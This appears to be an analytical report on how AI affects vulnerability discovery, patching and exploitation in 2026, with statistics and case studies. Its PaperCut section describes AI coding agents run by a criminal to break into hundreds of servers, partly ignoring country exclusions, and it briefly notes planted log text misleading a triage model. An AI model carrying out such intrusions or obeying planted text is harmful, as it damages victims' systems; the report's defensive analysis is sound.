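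The number of flaws fixed is also a sensible measure of a programme, alongside the share fixed. The bulk programmes do better on this measure, with 629 repairs from Anthropic's two routes and 506 from Patch the Planet, while Big Sleep's 94 per cent amounts to 82. The drawback is that 4,458 flaws Anthropic has reported remain open, as far as it knows. These add to maintainers' backlogs, and from January 2027 new reports will come with a 30- or 45-day deadline instead of 90.

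Companies that search their own code avoid most of these handovers. Lbath and colleagues, citing Mozilla, Chrome and Microsoft, report that three vendors shipped many times more fixes after doing so. These counts do not show how many flaws remain. Neither the 72 fixes from Google's CodeMender nor the 0.53 per cent rollback rate of OpenAI's Defense Factory shows what share of known flaws those systems repaired, so neither system can be compared with the programmes in the table.

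### How long a fix takes

The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' findings to vendors and gives the vendors 120 days to release a fix. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. In the most recent quarter the median was 148 days, but that figure is based on 28 cases from six weeks.

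The steady median repair times give only limited reassurance. They stay just below a 120-day limit, which suggests that many vendors work to the deadline. If so, the medians would hardly change if repairs became easier. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. The medians also cover only flaws that vendors fixed. If a vendor fixes 10 of 20 reported flaws in 100 days each, and later fixes 10 of 100 in the same time, its median stays the same while the number of unfixed flaws rises from 10 to 90.

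Chrome's public bug tracker shows some improvement. The median for reports from outside Google was 50 days in 2020–2023, 44 in 2025 and between 36 and 45 in 2026. For reports that name an AI system as the finder, it was 16 to 26 days. The AI-credited reports may come with better proofs and suggested patches, which would save developers time. They may also describe more severe or simpler flaws. The records do not show which of these explanations apply.

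Speed varies at least as much with the organisation. wolfSSL, a company with paying customers, says it takes a mean of 36 hours to fix a reported flaw. Curl confirmed September's severe flaw within hours and cut its release cycle from eight weeks to six to get the fix out, so users waited about a month. For lesser flaws, curl merges the fix as soon as it works but ships it with the next scheduled release, so the fix can be public for several weeks before most users can install it. Epoch AI's researchers exploited the same kind of gap in Firefox. In its glossary, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once a patch "has landed", so its 629 patched flaws may include some whose fixes were merged but not yet released.

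### Installing the fix

Verizon's annual breach report, which Lbath and colleagues cite, found that organisations had fully remediated only 26 per cent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Flaws in the KEV catalogue don't need a prediction, because attackers already use them, and they have a remedy. Better ranking could have helped fix the remaining 74 per cent only by freeing staff from less urgent work.

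An organisation that had patched 95 of 100 affected machines would presumably not count as having "fully" patched, though most of its machines would be safe. The figure is also from 2025, before the surge in disclosures, so it is a baseline for judging how AI affects patch installation and not yet evidence of an effect.

When attackers build exploits quickly, automatic updates do little to get machines patched first, but they still shorten the time in which attackers can use an exploit. In a study of 8.4 million vulnerable machines that Lbath and colleagues cite, half of the machines had the patch within 27 days for programs that update silently and within 41 days for programs that need the user's action. In the race model from the section on theory, those figures correspond to average waits of 39 and 59 days. If attackers need three days on average to build an exploit, they would finish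 before the patch is installed 93 per cent of the time with silent updates and 95 per cent with manual ones. The average period of exposure would be 36 days with silent updates, compared with 56 with manual ones.

Fixes reach software built from other people's components after a further delay, because each project has to adopt the repaired version. Tools can propose these updates automatically. In one study, projects accepted 65 per cent of such security updates, and only 3 per cent broke the build, but a different study found that most projects kept outdated components.

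### Who uses EPSS and AI for triage

An opinion article from O'Reilly says that more than 120 vendors build EPSS into their products. It also reports that Anthropic, in a security guide of April 2026, told teams to patch everything in the KEV catalogue and then "Use EPSS to prioritize the rest." Anthropic sells language models but recommended a purpose-built statistical model instead. The advice is consistent with the benchmark in which EPSS found far more of the exploited vulnerabilities than three general-purpose chat models did.

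A team can have a score on its dashboard without acting on it. The same article describes a security chief who in 2019 stopped treating every CVSS 9.8 flaw as an emergency but still puts CVSS in the official report, because auditors and the rules for payment cards and health data refer to severity. Many internal deadlines are also based on severity, with perhaps 15 days for critical flaws and 30 for high ones. The article proposes basing them on the probability of exploitation and the system's exposure instead. It also urges teams to record which flaws they prioritised and which ones attackers then used, so that each team can calculate coverage and efficiency for its own network.

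Evidence about language models in daily triage is thinner and comes from individual cases. The curl project uses AI heavily to find problems. Scans with several commercial tools led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and AI reviewers comment on proposed changes. But people still decide whether each report describes a vulnerability. Anthropic also relies on people, at outside firms, to make this judgement, although its models are stronger than almost anyone else's.

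Some security teams use language models for a related task, sorting alerts about possible intrusions. Lbath and colleagues cite a vendor's report of 80 per cent precision over 120 days of real use. In a separate test, a model missed at least 40.4 per cent of the attack alerts in one scenario, and in another study, text planted in the logs misled a model. Planted text could also affect vulnerability triage, because the reports come from strangers who want them accepted as genuine.

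Large organisations are better placed at every step because they can scan their own code, pay people to fix it and push updates to their users. The custom models that O'Reilly's article recommends require an inventory of systems, records of past repairs and logs of attacks, which a small business may not have. Curl, one of the most widely installed programs in the world, depends on a few people and on support contracts. The project was offered early access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed the agreement and waited for weeks but never received access, though someone who had it eventually scanned curl for the project. Such a scan adds to the maintainers' backlog unless it comes with funding or extra people. Stenberg has asked the companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but he expects little to change.

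### Which defences have good evidence

Lbath and colleagues graded 15 proposed defences by the quality of the evidence for them. Evidence is strong if it shows that real deployment improved security, if a second organisation or several years of data confirm the improvement, and if it does not rely only on a vendor's claims. Evidence is moderate if it includes any measured result on real software, again not from a vendor alone. All other evidence is weak.

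| Defence | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe programming languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025 |
| Removing code that attackers can reach | Moderate | Tailoring the Linux kernel removed 50–85% of its attack surface |
| Scanning one's own code | Moderate | Three vendors shipped many times more fixes |
| AI patches with human review | Moderate | Maintainers merged 69% of one programme's patches |
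| Automatic updates of components | Moderate | Projects accepted 65% of security updates |
| Updates by default | Moderate | Half of machines patched in 27 days, against 41 |
| Dividing programs into isolated compartments | Moderate | Reports of one kind of Chrome flaw fell from 9 to 2 in six months |
| Mathematical proofs of correctness with AI | Weak | One vendor proved 239 entry points free of crashes, for limited inputs |
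| Proof with each report | Weak | No measured effect |
| Automatic checking of patches | Weak | 85% agreement with a careful human on a benchmark |
| Giving users and programs minimal access | Weak | No measured effect |
| Isolating systems that cannot be patched | Weak | No measured effect |
| Running several independent versions | Weak | Three AI-written versions gave 43% of the expected gain |
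| AI detection of intrusions | Weak | 80% precision, by a vendor's account |
| Access controls on AI models | Weak | No measured effect on misuse |

The grades measure how well researchers have studied each defence, and newer methods have had less time to accumulate evidence. Established methods of secure design get the highest grades and most AI-based ones the lowest. However, scanning one's own code and human-reviewed AI patches are graded moderate, while minimal access, which security experts have recommended for decades, is graded weak. No study in the review tested any of the 15 defences against attackers who use AI.

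The one strong result, Android's improvement, may not carry over fully to other projects. It came mostly from writing new code in memory-safe languages, which prevent a class of programming mistake common in C, the language of curl and the Linux kernel. Stenberg estimates that such a language would have prevented 14 (17 per cent) of the 81 vulnerabilities that curl had confirmed in 2026 by November. Old code also has to be translated before it benefits. AI has made translation cheaper. In autumn 2026 someone published a version of curl that AI agents had rewritten in the memory-safe language Rust, reportedly for $8,600. The work took about three weeks, and in that time curl's maintainers made some 200 bug fixes that the copy lacks.

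## What public vulnerability and attack records show

If AI is shifting the balance between attackers and defenders in practice, records of disclosed and exploited vulnerabilities should show it. In 2026 disclosures more than doubled, and a larger share of them were severe. Attackers also exploited more vulnerabilities, but that number rose no faster than disclosures. Most measures show no change in how soon attacks follow disclosure, but the data end in mid-2026, before most of the increase in disclosures.

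### The surge in disclosures

Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 CVE records published between January and October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. In late September, experts expected about 96,000 records for the whole year, according to Greig (2026) in *Google*. If November and December match October, the total will pass 120,000.

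More than half of the ten-month total appeared after June. Figures in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) imply about 35,000 records in the first half of the year, which leaves about 54,000 for the next four months. The report is by VulnCheck, which sells data on exploited vulnerabilities.

The size of the increase varies by source. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), which uses the company's own collection, counts only 21,667 disclosures in the first half of 2026, 8 per cent more than in the previous period. The number of CVE records also depends on how readily organisations issue them. Six issuers (GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft) account for two thirds of the increase that Lbath and colleagues found, and VulnCheck says it deliberately expanded its issuing. About 5,000 records from January to August mention the Linux kernel.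 *ИИ меняет поиск уязвимостей* (Antipov, 2026) reports that Google's analysts knew of no exploited zero-day among these records, and that automatic numbering in some open-source projects can inflate the totals.

Changes in numbering are unlikely to explain the whole increase, because it covers every class of vulnerability and about two thirds of the largest issuers. Software makers issued 2.8 times as many records for their own products as a year earlier. Between 2019 and 2025, that number never grew more than 1.3-fold in a year. Records from third parties, such as researchers and bounty programmes, grew only 1.6-fold. Lbath and colleagues infer that the owners of code have gained the most so far from AI discovery of vulnerabilities. Some makers may also have started issuing CVE numbers for flaws they used to fix without announcing.

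### More severe flaws, and older ones

The share of records rated Critical or High, meaning a CVSS score of 7 or more, rose from 46 per cent in 2025 to 56 per cent in July to October 2026. Lbath and colleagues used the issuer's own score where there was one, otherwise CISA's, and failing that the NVD's. The rise also appears within the same issuers and types of flaw. With the mix of issuers held at that of 2025, the share rose by about four points a year, from 38 per cent in 2023 to 46 per cent in 2025, then jumped to 57 per cent in July to October 2026.

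For a team that fixes everything with a score of 7 or more, the change is larger than ten points suggests. If 56 per cent of October's records qualify, the rule selects about 9,500 new vulnerabilities in a month, compared with about 1,800 in an average month of 2025. (The October figure is rough, because many recent records have no score yet.)

Google Threat Intelligence Group uses a stricter scale. It calls a vulnerability high-risk if attackers could reliably do notable, direct and usually widespread damage without a major obstacle. By Antipov's account, high-risk disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August, but were only 3 per cent of August's total.

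From July to October 2026, severe bugs that were at least ten years old were also reported 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025, depending on the type of software. Lbath and colleagues measured age from the release that introduced the bug to its fix. Most of the increase followed the overall rise in records, but the share of old bugs among those with a known age also grew, by 6 to 9 percentage points. The researchers know the age for most Linux kernel records but for only 2 to 3 per cent of the others, so the finding is weak evidence about most software. They see no sign yet that old bugs are running out.

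### How much of the rise comes from AI

Between January and October 2026, 2,290 records named an AI system as the finder, compared with 268 in 2025. These records made up 2.4 to 2.8 per cent of the total in each quarter of 2026, and only about 4 per cent of the increase in total records since 2025.

These figures are a lower bound because CVE records have no standard field for the tool that found a flaw. Only 43 per cent of the records from 2026 name a finder, and a person who used AI may take the credit without mentioning it. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, notes that cloud providers often fix AI-found flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number. Lbath and colleagues also include records that credit the operator of an AI system, so the count may include a few human discoveries, but this error is probably much smaller than the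 undercount.

There is some indirect evidence that AI contributed more. Records credited 10,326 different finders in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders' share of the credits had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51 per cent, but it rose to 70 per cent in the 2026 records. Capable AI tools are an obvious reason why so many newcomers could suddenly find flaws. But these figures count names, so someone who uses two names is counted twice.

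AI still doesn't account for all the rest, because issuers changed their practices, and people had other reasons to look for flaws and other tools to find them. Microsoft's April 2026 security update was its second largest on record, but the company said it did not reflect a significant increase in AI-driven discoveries, according to Recorded Future's *AI Hype vs. Reality*. AI products also add to the total because they are new software with their own flaws. Google's analysts counted more than 1,500 vulnerabilities in AI-related products in the first eight months of 2026. The public records are consistent with AI having found anywhere from a few per cent of the year's flaws to most of them. Requiring each record to name the discovery tool would narrow that range.

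### How many vulnerabilities attackers exploit

Estimates of how many vulnerabilities attackers exploited in 2025 differ enormously, mainly because the sources watch different systems and count different events.

| Source | What it counts | Number in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google Threat Intelligence Group | Exploited vulnerabilities that its analysts recorded | 127 |
| Recorded Future | Vulnerabilities that it identified as actively exploited | 446 |
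| VulnCheck | Vulnerabilities of any age with their first evidence of exploitation | 884 |
| Empirical Security | Vulnerabilities of any age with a recorded attack | about 12,000 a month |

A third of VulnCheck's 495 entries for early 2026 are flaws in website management systems, many of them in WordPress plug-ins. Patchstack, a company that specialises in WordPress security, was the first to report 70 of the 495. Such a source is less likely to notice attacks on routers or on a ministry's internal network. CISA's catalogue also has gaps. VulnCheck's decoy machines recorded attacks on 61 of the 495 vulnerabilities, according to its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

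Trends within one source are more reliable than comparisons between sources. VulnCheck found 10 per cent more newly exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while CVE records grew by 45 per cent. The ratio of newly exploited vulnerabilities to new records fell from a peak of 2.7 per cent in late 2023 to 1.4 per cent. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports faster growth in Google's figures, from an average of 10.5 exploited vulnerabilities a month in 2025 to 18 a month from January to August 2026. Disclosures also nearly doubled, so the exploited share stayed about the same as in 2025, at 0.23 per cent.

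Efficiency falls as the base rate falls. The drop in VulnCheck's ratio since 2023 would therefore nearly double the number of repairs needed to catch each exploited vulnerability, even if a rule distinguished exploited vulnerabilities from the rest as well as before.

### Why sources disagree about speed

Depending on the source, the average time from disclosure to attack is minus 7 days, 2 to 5 days, or 80 days. The sources measure the time between different events, include different vulnerabilities and use different kinds of average.

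| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm | Patch | First observed attack | Mean of 63 days in 2018–2019, 5 in 2023, an estimated −7 in 2025 |
| Lbath and colleagues | CVE record | Listing in CISA's KEV catalogue, if within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days every year from 2022 to 2026 |
| VulnCheck | CVE record | First evidence of exploitation, at any age | Median of 120 days in 2025, 80 in early 2026 |

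Lbath and colleagues, citing Mandiant's figures, point out that the time from patch to first attack fell from 63 days to 5 before language models were finding flaws in real software. Only the later fall, from 5 days to minus 7, could be partly due to AI. A negative figure means the first attack came before the patch.

A few attacks that come long before a patch can make the mean number of days from patch to first attack negative, even if nothing else changes. Suppose analysts record this number for ten vulnerabilities each year.

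| Year | Days from patch to first attack | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | −24, −12, 1, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, 20, 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Second | −110, −46, 1, 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, 20, 30 | −7 | 5 |

The mean falls by 12 days because two zero-day attacks began earlier. The median stays at 5 days, and attackers still attack before the patch in two cases out of ten. Attackers may have kept the two zero-days secret for longer, or investigators may have become better at tracing attacks back to their start. Google Threat Intelligence Group says that its zero-day figures may change as past incidents are discovered.

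Mandiant's mean could also have fallen because zero-days became more common, but the other sources don't show a lasting increase. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that attackers had exploited 23.6 per cent of its newly listed vulnerabilities by the day the CVE record was published in 2024, and 29.0 per cent in 2025. The share fell to 23.4 per cent in the first half of 2026. In CISA's catalogue, it was between 24 and 30 per cent every year from 2022, again counting only vulnerabilities listed within 90 days.

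The steady median for CISA's catalogue is weaker evidence than it looks. The 90-day limit leaves out most of the catalogue. In the ThreatLens study, the median entry was added 639 days after the vulnerability was published. The median also measures the time until CISA lists a vulnerability, which may be some time after the first attack. If attackers cut the time they needed from eight hours to four, but CISA still took three days to confirm an attack, the median would hardly change.

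Rapid7 (2026), another security company, reports that the median time from publication to a KEV listing fell in 2025. This does not necessarily contradict Lbath and colleagues, since a median without the 90-day limit can fall simply because CISA lists fewer old flaws.

VulnCheck's fall from 120 days to 80 has a similar cause. Its figures for each interval show where the change happened.

| Time from CVE record to first evidence of exploitation | 2025 (884 cases) | First half of 2026 (495 cases) |
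|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of the record | 29.0% | 23.4% |
| 1 to 31 days | 9.0% | 15.2% |
| 32 to 365 days | 25.8% | 31.5% |
| 1 to 2 years | 10.4% | 11.3% |
| More than 2 years | 25.8% | 18.6% |

In both 2025 and early 2026, attackers exploited about 38 per cent of these vulnerabilities within the first month. The median fell because the share of vulnerabilities more than two years old fell from about a quarter to under a fifth. Without those older vulnerabilities, the median would have been just under a month in 2025 and just over a month in early 2026. A surge in disclosures alone can produce this effect, even if attackers take as long as before to exploit each vulnerability, because it gives them more new ones to choose from.

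Lbath and colleagues found that published exploit code appeared later in 2026, a median of 5 days after the vulnerability's record, compared with 1 to 2 days from 2020 to 2025. The quality of the code may also have fallen. VulnCheck (2026) counted more than 14,400 exploits for vulnerabilities from 2025 and attributes much of the growth in exploits to AI-generated code, some of which does not work. Lower-quality code could make predictors that rely on published exploits, such as EPSS, less accurate.

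### What patching can still do

Faster patching cannot prevent attacks that come before the patch. In VulnCheck's data for early 2026, a company that installed every fix on the day the CVE record was published would have beaten the first attack on 77 per cent of the exploited vulnerabilities and been too late for the other 23 per cent. Patching can therefore still be useful when the mean is negative. In the invented example, a fast operator would be in time for eight flaws out of ten.

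A secret zero-day often has few victims at first, so even a late patch protects operators whom attackers have not yet reached. But it may not remove an intruder who is already inside. After attackers exploited two zero-days in Citrix's NetScaler products in September 2026, Mandiant's chief technology officer advised customers to check their systems for signs of a break-in before patching, as Mascellino reports. To defend against attacks that come before a patch, operators have to detect intruders and limit how far they can get, or rely on someone finding the flaw before attackers do.

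### Attacks on flaws that AI found

In July 2026, Garrity reported that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, or 1.3 per cent. The list combined Garrity's record of flaws credited to Anthropic with data from a Berkeley research initiative. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) described this as the same rate as for vulnerabilities found without AI, because VulnCheck's overall ratio for the period was 1.4 per cent.

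The two percentages measure different things. The 1.3 per cent is the share of vulnerabilities in a fixed group that attackers have exploited. The 1.4 per cent is the number of newly exploited vulnerabilities, including ones many years old, divided by the number of new CVE records. A fairer comparison would be with the vulnerabilities published in the first half of 2026. The intervals in the table suggest that attackers had exploited between 0.5 and 1 per cent of those by the end of June. On that basis, the rate for AI-found flaws was higher than average.

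That difference may not be real either. With only 14 cases, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.7 to 2.2 per cent. Some of the AI-found flaws may also date from before 2026, giving attackers more time to use them. Researchers could test this by matching each AI-found flaw with others from the same product, month and severity level, and following them all for a year.

Google's analysis gives a reason to expect a higher rate. Half of the vulnerabilities that AI had probably discovered let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26 per cent of the others, and the analysts rated 39 per cent of the AI-found flaws as low-risk, compared with 69 per cent of the others. But Lbath and colleagues found that records naming an AI finder had about the same share of Critical and High ratings as other records from the same issuers. The AI-found flaws in Google's data therefore probably look worse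 mainly because researchers point their AI tools at important software, which is largely the analysts' explanation too.

An AI agent called Hacktron found one of these flaws, in remote-access software from BeyondTrust, which released a fix in February 2026. Google's analysts saw one group exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. Publishing a flaw can help attackers in this way, and in Rescorla's model the harm falls on operators who patch slowly. Google calls such cases an early indicator and not yet a trend.

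Garrity also notes that Anthropic's 23,019 reported findings had produced 126 CVE records, and that attackers had exploited one of those 126 flaws. Garrity concludes that the dangers of AI discovery have been overhyped. The figures show that published AI findings have not yet led to mass exploitation. They reveal little about the thousands of findings that were still private, because VulnCheck can check a flaw against its list of attacks only if the flaw has a CVE number. They also leave out flaws that attackers found with AI, because these enter the records as ordinary zero-days.

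### Google's finding and the steady medians

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Its main evidence on exploitation is that attackers used 141 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. This is compatible with Lbath and colleagues' finding that the time to attack has not shifted noticeably, because attackers can exploit more vulnerabilities without exploiting any of them sooner.

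Most of the increase in Google's count came from n-days, vulnerabilities that were already public when attackers first used them. Zero-days rose from 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026, while the remainder, n-days, rose from about 2.5 to about 7. VulnCheck found a similar pattern. In all of 2025, it counted 80 vulnerabilities that were first known to be exploited 1 to 31 days after publication, and it counted 75 in the first half of 2026 alone. The number exploited on or before the day of publication fell slightly, from an average of 128 per half-year in 2025 to 116 in the first half of 2026.

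Google's figures also suggest that the whole increase was in high-risk vulnerabilities. Attackers exploited 28 of these in 2025 and 75 in the first eight months of 2026, according to Markovic. If the totals include them, attackers exploited 99 other vulnerabilities in 2025 and 66 in the first eight months of 2026, or 8.25 a month in both periods. However, if Google's analysts sometimes raise a vulnerability's risk rating after they see an attack, those changes explain part of this pattern.

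The increase in n-day attacks is consistent with attackers using AI to turn patches into exploits, as models have done in experiments, but Google did not measure whether attackers were doing this. Its analysts write only that "it is possible" that attackers find AI tools more useful for this work than for discovering new zero-days. Disclosures also roughly doubled, which would have given attackers a larger choice of dangerous n-days even without AI. There is much better evidence that AI is changing the discovery of vulnerabilities than that it is changing their exploitation.

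The periods covered may matter more than any difference in method. VulnCheck's data end in June, and Lbath and colleagues' times to attack cover only records published up to mid-July. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that exploited Firefox in tests, came out in August. Google's data run to the end of August and include 22 exploited zero-days for that month, compared with an average of about nine a month over the previous seven. One unusual month could be chance, especially as some attacks use several zero-days together. Still, the steady medians come from the period before capable models became freely available, and it is too early to assume they have held since.

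### Three explanations for the steady time to attack

Lbath and colleagues say that the records cannot yet show whether defenders have kept up with the extra flaws, attackers are not yet using AI at scale, or attackers are using it at scale in ways the catalogues miss.

The steady time from report to fix supports the idea that defenders have kept up, but it cannot explain the steady time to attack. CISA also counts failed attempts, so its catalogue might look much the same even if every company had installed every patch on the first day. To test whether defenders have kept up, researchers would need to know what share of exposed machines had the fix when each attack began, and how many of the attacked machines were broken into. If defenders have kept up, break-ins per exploited vulnerability should be steady or falling. Verizon found that organisations had fully fixed only 26 per cent of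 known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025, which makes that argument harder to support.

VulnCheck's data fit the view that attackers have not yet scaled up. It counted roughly 200 vulnerabilities from the first half of 2026 that attackers exploited within 31 days of publication. The comparable figures for 2024 and 2025 were 196 and 194, even though far more flaws were disclosed in 2026. Recorded Future argues that an attacker has to turn a flaw into a reliable exploit, match it to a target and fit it into a worthwhile attack, and that few flaws justify this work. If attackers' time is the limit, more disclosures will not produce many more attacks, but AI that does the work for them might. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (November 2026) describes such a shift as already under way. If the shift is large, the number of flaws exploited in their first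 month should grow faster than disclosures in the second half of 2026, and more separate groups should attack each flaw.

The catalogues miss some attacks, such as those VulnCheck saw on 49 vulnerabilities that CISA had not listed. They also leave out flaws without a CVE number, such as those in a company's own website or in a cloud service, and AI may make such one-off targets easier to attack. The best test would be to investigate a random sample of break-ins, perhaps from insurance claims, and record how each attacker got in, whether the flaw had a CVE number and whether any catalogue listed it. If the share of break-ins through unlisted flaws grew from year to year, a steady number of catalogue listings would be hiding a real increase in attacks. Decoy machines that stayed the same each year could also record the hours from each patch to the first attempted attack, which would show changes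 too fast for CISA's listing dates to capture.

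## Reports of attacks that used AI

Catalogues of exploited vulnerabilities seldom record which tools the attackers used, but companies that investigate individual incidents sometimes find out. Their reports can show that attackers used AI, how fast they worked and how many organisations they broke into, but not how common such attacks are, because investigators mostly detect AI when attackers are careless, and companies choose which findings to publish. No one can rerun an attack without AI to see whether it would still have happened. Most of these companies sell security products or AI models, so they benefit from attention to the threat.

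### A zero-day with an invented severity score

On 11 May 2026, Google's threat analysts reported the first zero-day exploit that they believed attackers had developed with AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), a criminal group wrote a program to bypass two-factor authentication in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems, and planned to use it on many targets at once. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, so the attackers would presumably still have needed valid passwords. Google reported the flaw to the tool's maker, and a patch followed.

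The analysts had high confidence that a model had helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit. The exploit's code included a made-up severity score, textbook formatting and explanatory notes of a kind common in models' training data. These are good signs that a model wrote the code, but weak evidence about who found the flaw, because a criminal could have found it by hand and then asked a chatbot to write the exploit. The flaw was a mistake in the login logic. Language models spot such mistakes more easily than older scanning tools do, but people find them too.

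It is also unclear what stopped the attack. SiliconANGLE reports that the attackers' own errors probably interfered with it. The Next Web's *Google found the first AI-generated zero-day exploit* credits Google, saying that its AI agent Big Sleep found the flaw before the attack began. SiliconANGLE mentions Big Sleep only as a defence that Google is promoting, so The Next Web's claim needs confirmation.

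EPSS and the KEV catalogue could not have warned operators, because the flaw was not yet public and had no CVE record. Neither news account names the product, so readers can't check how the tools rated the flaw afterwards.

Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, said that for every zero-day traced to AI there are probably many more. This is plausible, since an attacker can quickly delete notes in a program that suggest AI wrote it, but the number is unknown. Google has more direct evidence when attackers use its own models. For example, it saw a group with suspected links to China pushing Gemini to look for flaws in router software. Such records show what attackers asked for, but not whether they used the answers in an attack. Google can't monitor other companies' models this way, and it believes the criminals behind the zero-day did not use Gemini.

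### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut makes software that schools and offices use to manage printing. In August 2026 it disclosed two flaws that together let an outsider run commands on a PaperCut server without logging in. Four days later an attacker, probably a Russian speaker, began using AI agents to exploit them. GreyNoise had been watching the attacker's server since July. The table follows the timeline in its report, *ai orchestrated campaign against papercut ng mf*, with times in UTC.

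| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its advisory |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker starts work with an empty folder |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at a target in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that target's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass attack begins, reaching 11 organisations in 26 seconds |
| 1 September, 23:12 | More than 223 servers compromised |
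| 2 September, 15:45 | Last recorded break-in |

The agents broke into at least 440 servers, belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. They collected login credentials from 280 of the servers but took full control of the network at only 12 organisations, partly because the attacker had not yet returned to many of the victims when GreyNoise last looked. The full takeovers took between 5 and 144 minutes. Almost half of the servers were in education, which GreyNoise attributes mainly to PaperCut's customer base.

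Ordinary defences stopped some of the attacks. Cloudflare's web firewall blocked at least one. One of the attacker's files from 1 September listed 291 failed targets, grouped by the reason for failure. On 60 of them, the agents ran code but failed at the next step.

The evidence of AI use is much better here than for Google's zero-day, because the attacker left a folder of working files open to the internet. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes progress notes in which an assistant recorded what "the user" had asked for, what had failed and what to try next. GreyNoise found that the agents used a DeepSeek model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, instead of one of OpenAI's models, so the attacker didn't need one of the restricted American models. Both firms sell security services, but they published server addresses and file names that other investigators can check.

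A human was still involved. The agents asked for permission to continue at one point, and the attacker interrupted a long scan at another. The attacker told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but 20 of the 440 servers were in countries on that list, including nine in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise interprets this as the agents not following their instructions. Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker kept changing the exclusions and later gave a new instruction to exclude South Africa and Brazil, so poor upkeep of the list could be part of the explanation.

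Criminals had exploited PaperCut before, so someone might well have attacked these flaws without AI. Blackpoint Cyber saw no new technique and concluded that AI mainly reduced the human work of writing the tools, sorting out failures and tracking hundreds of targets. A skilled team might have matched the agents' speed, but one person would have been much less likely to. Neither firm established how many people were behind the campaign.

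Past attacks on PaperCut would have tended to raise the flaws' EPSS scores, since the vendor is one of the model's features. Public exploit code would have raised the scores further, but the attack did not depend on it because the agents worked out their own exploit from the patch. A KEV listing would have come too late for most victims. Even if CISA had listed the flaws on 31 August, the day of the first break-in, operators who took the three days that its directive allows for the worst cases would have finished on 3 September, the day after the last recorded break-in.

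A deadline three days after the advisory, by contrast, would have fallen on 30 August, a day before the attack. Operators could have justified that deadline without a forecast, because the server was open to the internet and an outsider could take it over without a password. But few organisations patch that fast. If patching took 30 days on average, as in the race model, about 85 per cent of servers would still have lacked the fix when the mass attack began on the fifth day.

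### The PHP flaws

PHP is the programming language behind about 70 per cent of websites. Riley (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell attacks began four days before patches, Amazon says* that in August 2026 an audit funded by OpenAI used an AI model to show that two flaws, which had been in PHP's code for years, could be exploited in practice. Researchers at OpenAI and the security companies Wiz and Calif reported the flaws, according to The Hacker News. The details leaked on 20 October, and PHP's maintainers released the fix the next day.

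Attackers tried to exploit the flaw before it was fixed. Tsai (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, quotes a post by Amazon's threat team, whose honeypots recorded an attempt on 17 October, four days before the fix. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a separate set of honeypots that recorded their first attempt about 16 hours before the fix. Amazon does not know where the attacker of 17 October got the exploit or whether it would have worked on a real system. Its post contains no evidence that this attacker used AI.

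The source of that exploit matters for the balance between attackers and defenders. If the attacker found the flaws independently, the researchers' reports led to a fix for flaws that attackers already knew about. If someone who knew about the flaws leaked them, the reports helped cause the attack, which is the danger in Rescorla's model. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, OpenAI said that AI found the flaws before attackers did. The known dates fit that claim, but honeypots show only the earliest attempt that anyone noticed. OpenAI and Wiz, which credited AI in the headline of its announcement, both have an interest in the claim.

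It would be unusual for three finders to report the same flaws if they worked independently. Ozment found that only 7.7 per cent of Microsoft's flaws had even two independent finders. Similar AI tools may have made a collision more likely here, but the number of people who search software as important as PHP would also make one more likely. One case can't show how often collisions happen. To show that, maintainers would need to publish the share of all their reports that duplicate an earlier one, with the dates.

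Cloudflare saw thousands of exploitation attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the end of the day. By 22 October, nobody had tied this traffic to a confirmed break-in, and the security company Defiant had found none on the more than 5 million WordPress sites it protects. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, found that most of the public exploit code worked only in laboratory conditions. Sophos, another security company, had reported a successful attack and then withdrawn the report. Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, told Greig that some companies used "exploitation" to mean targeted attacks by capable groups, while others counted attempts that could not work.

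Successful attacks followed on a small scale. Within days, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity recorded one against a honeypot. The security company Dream then reported an apparently Chinese, AI-assisted campaign that had taken over 25 servers, some in a network linked to the US government. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, counts 24 compromised firewalls in four countries, probably from the same campaign. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

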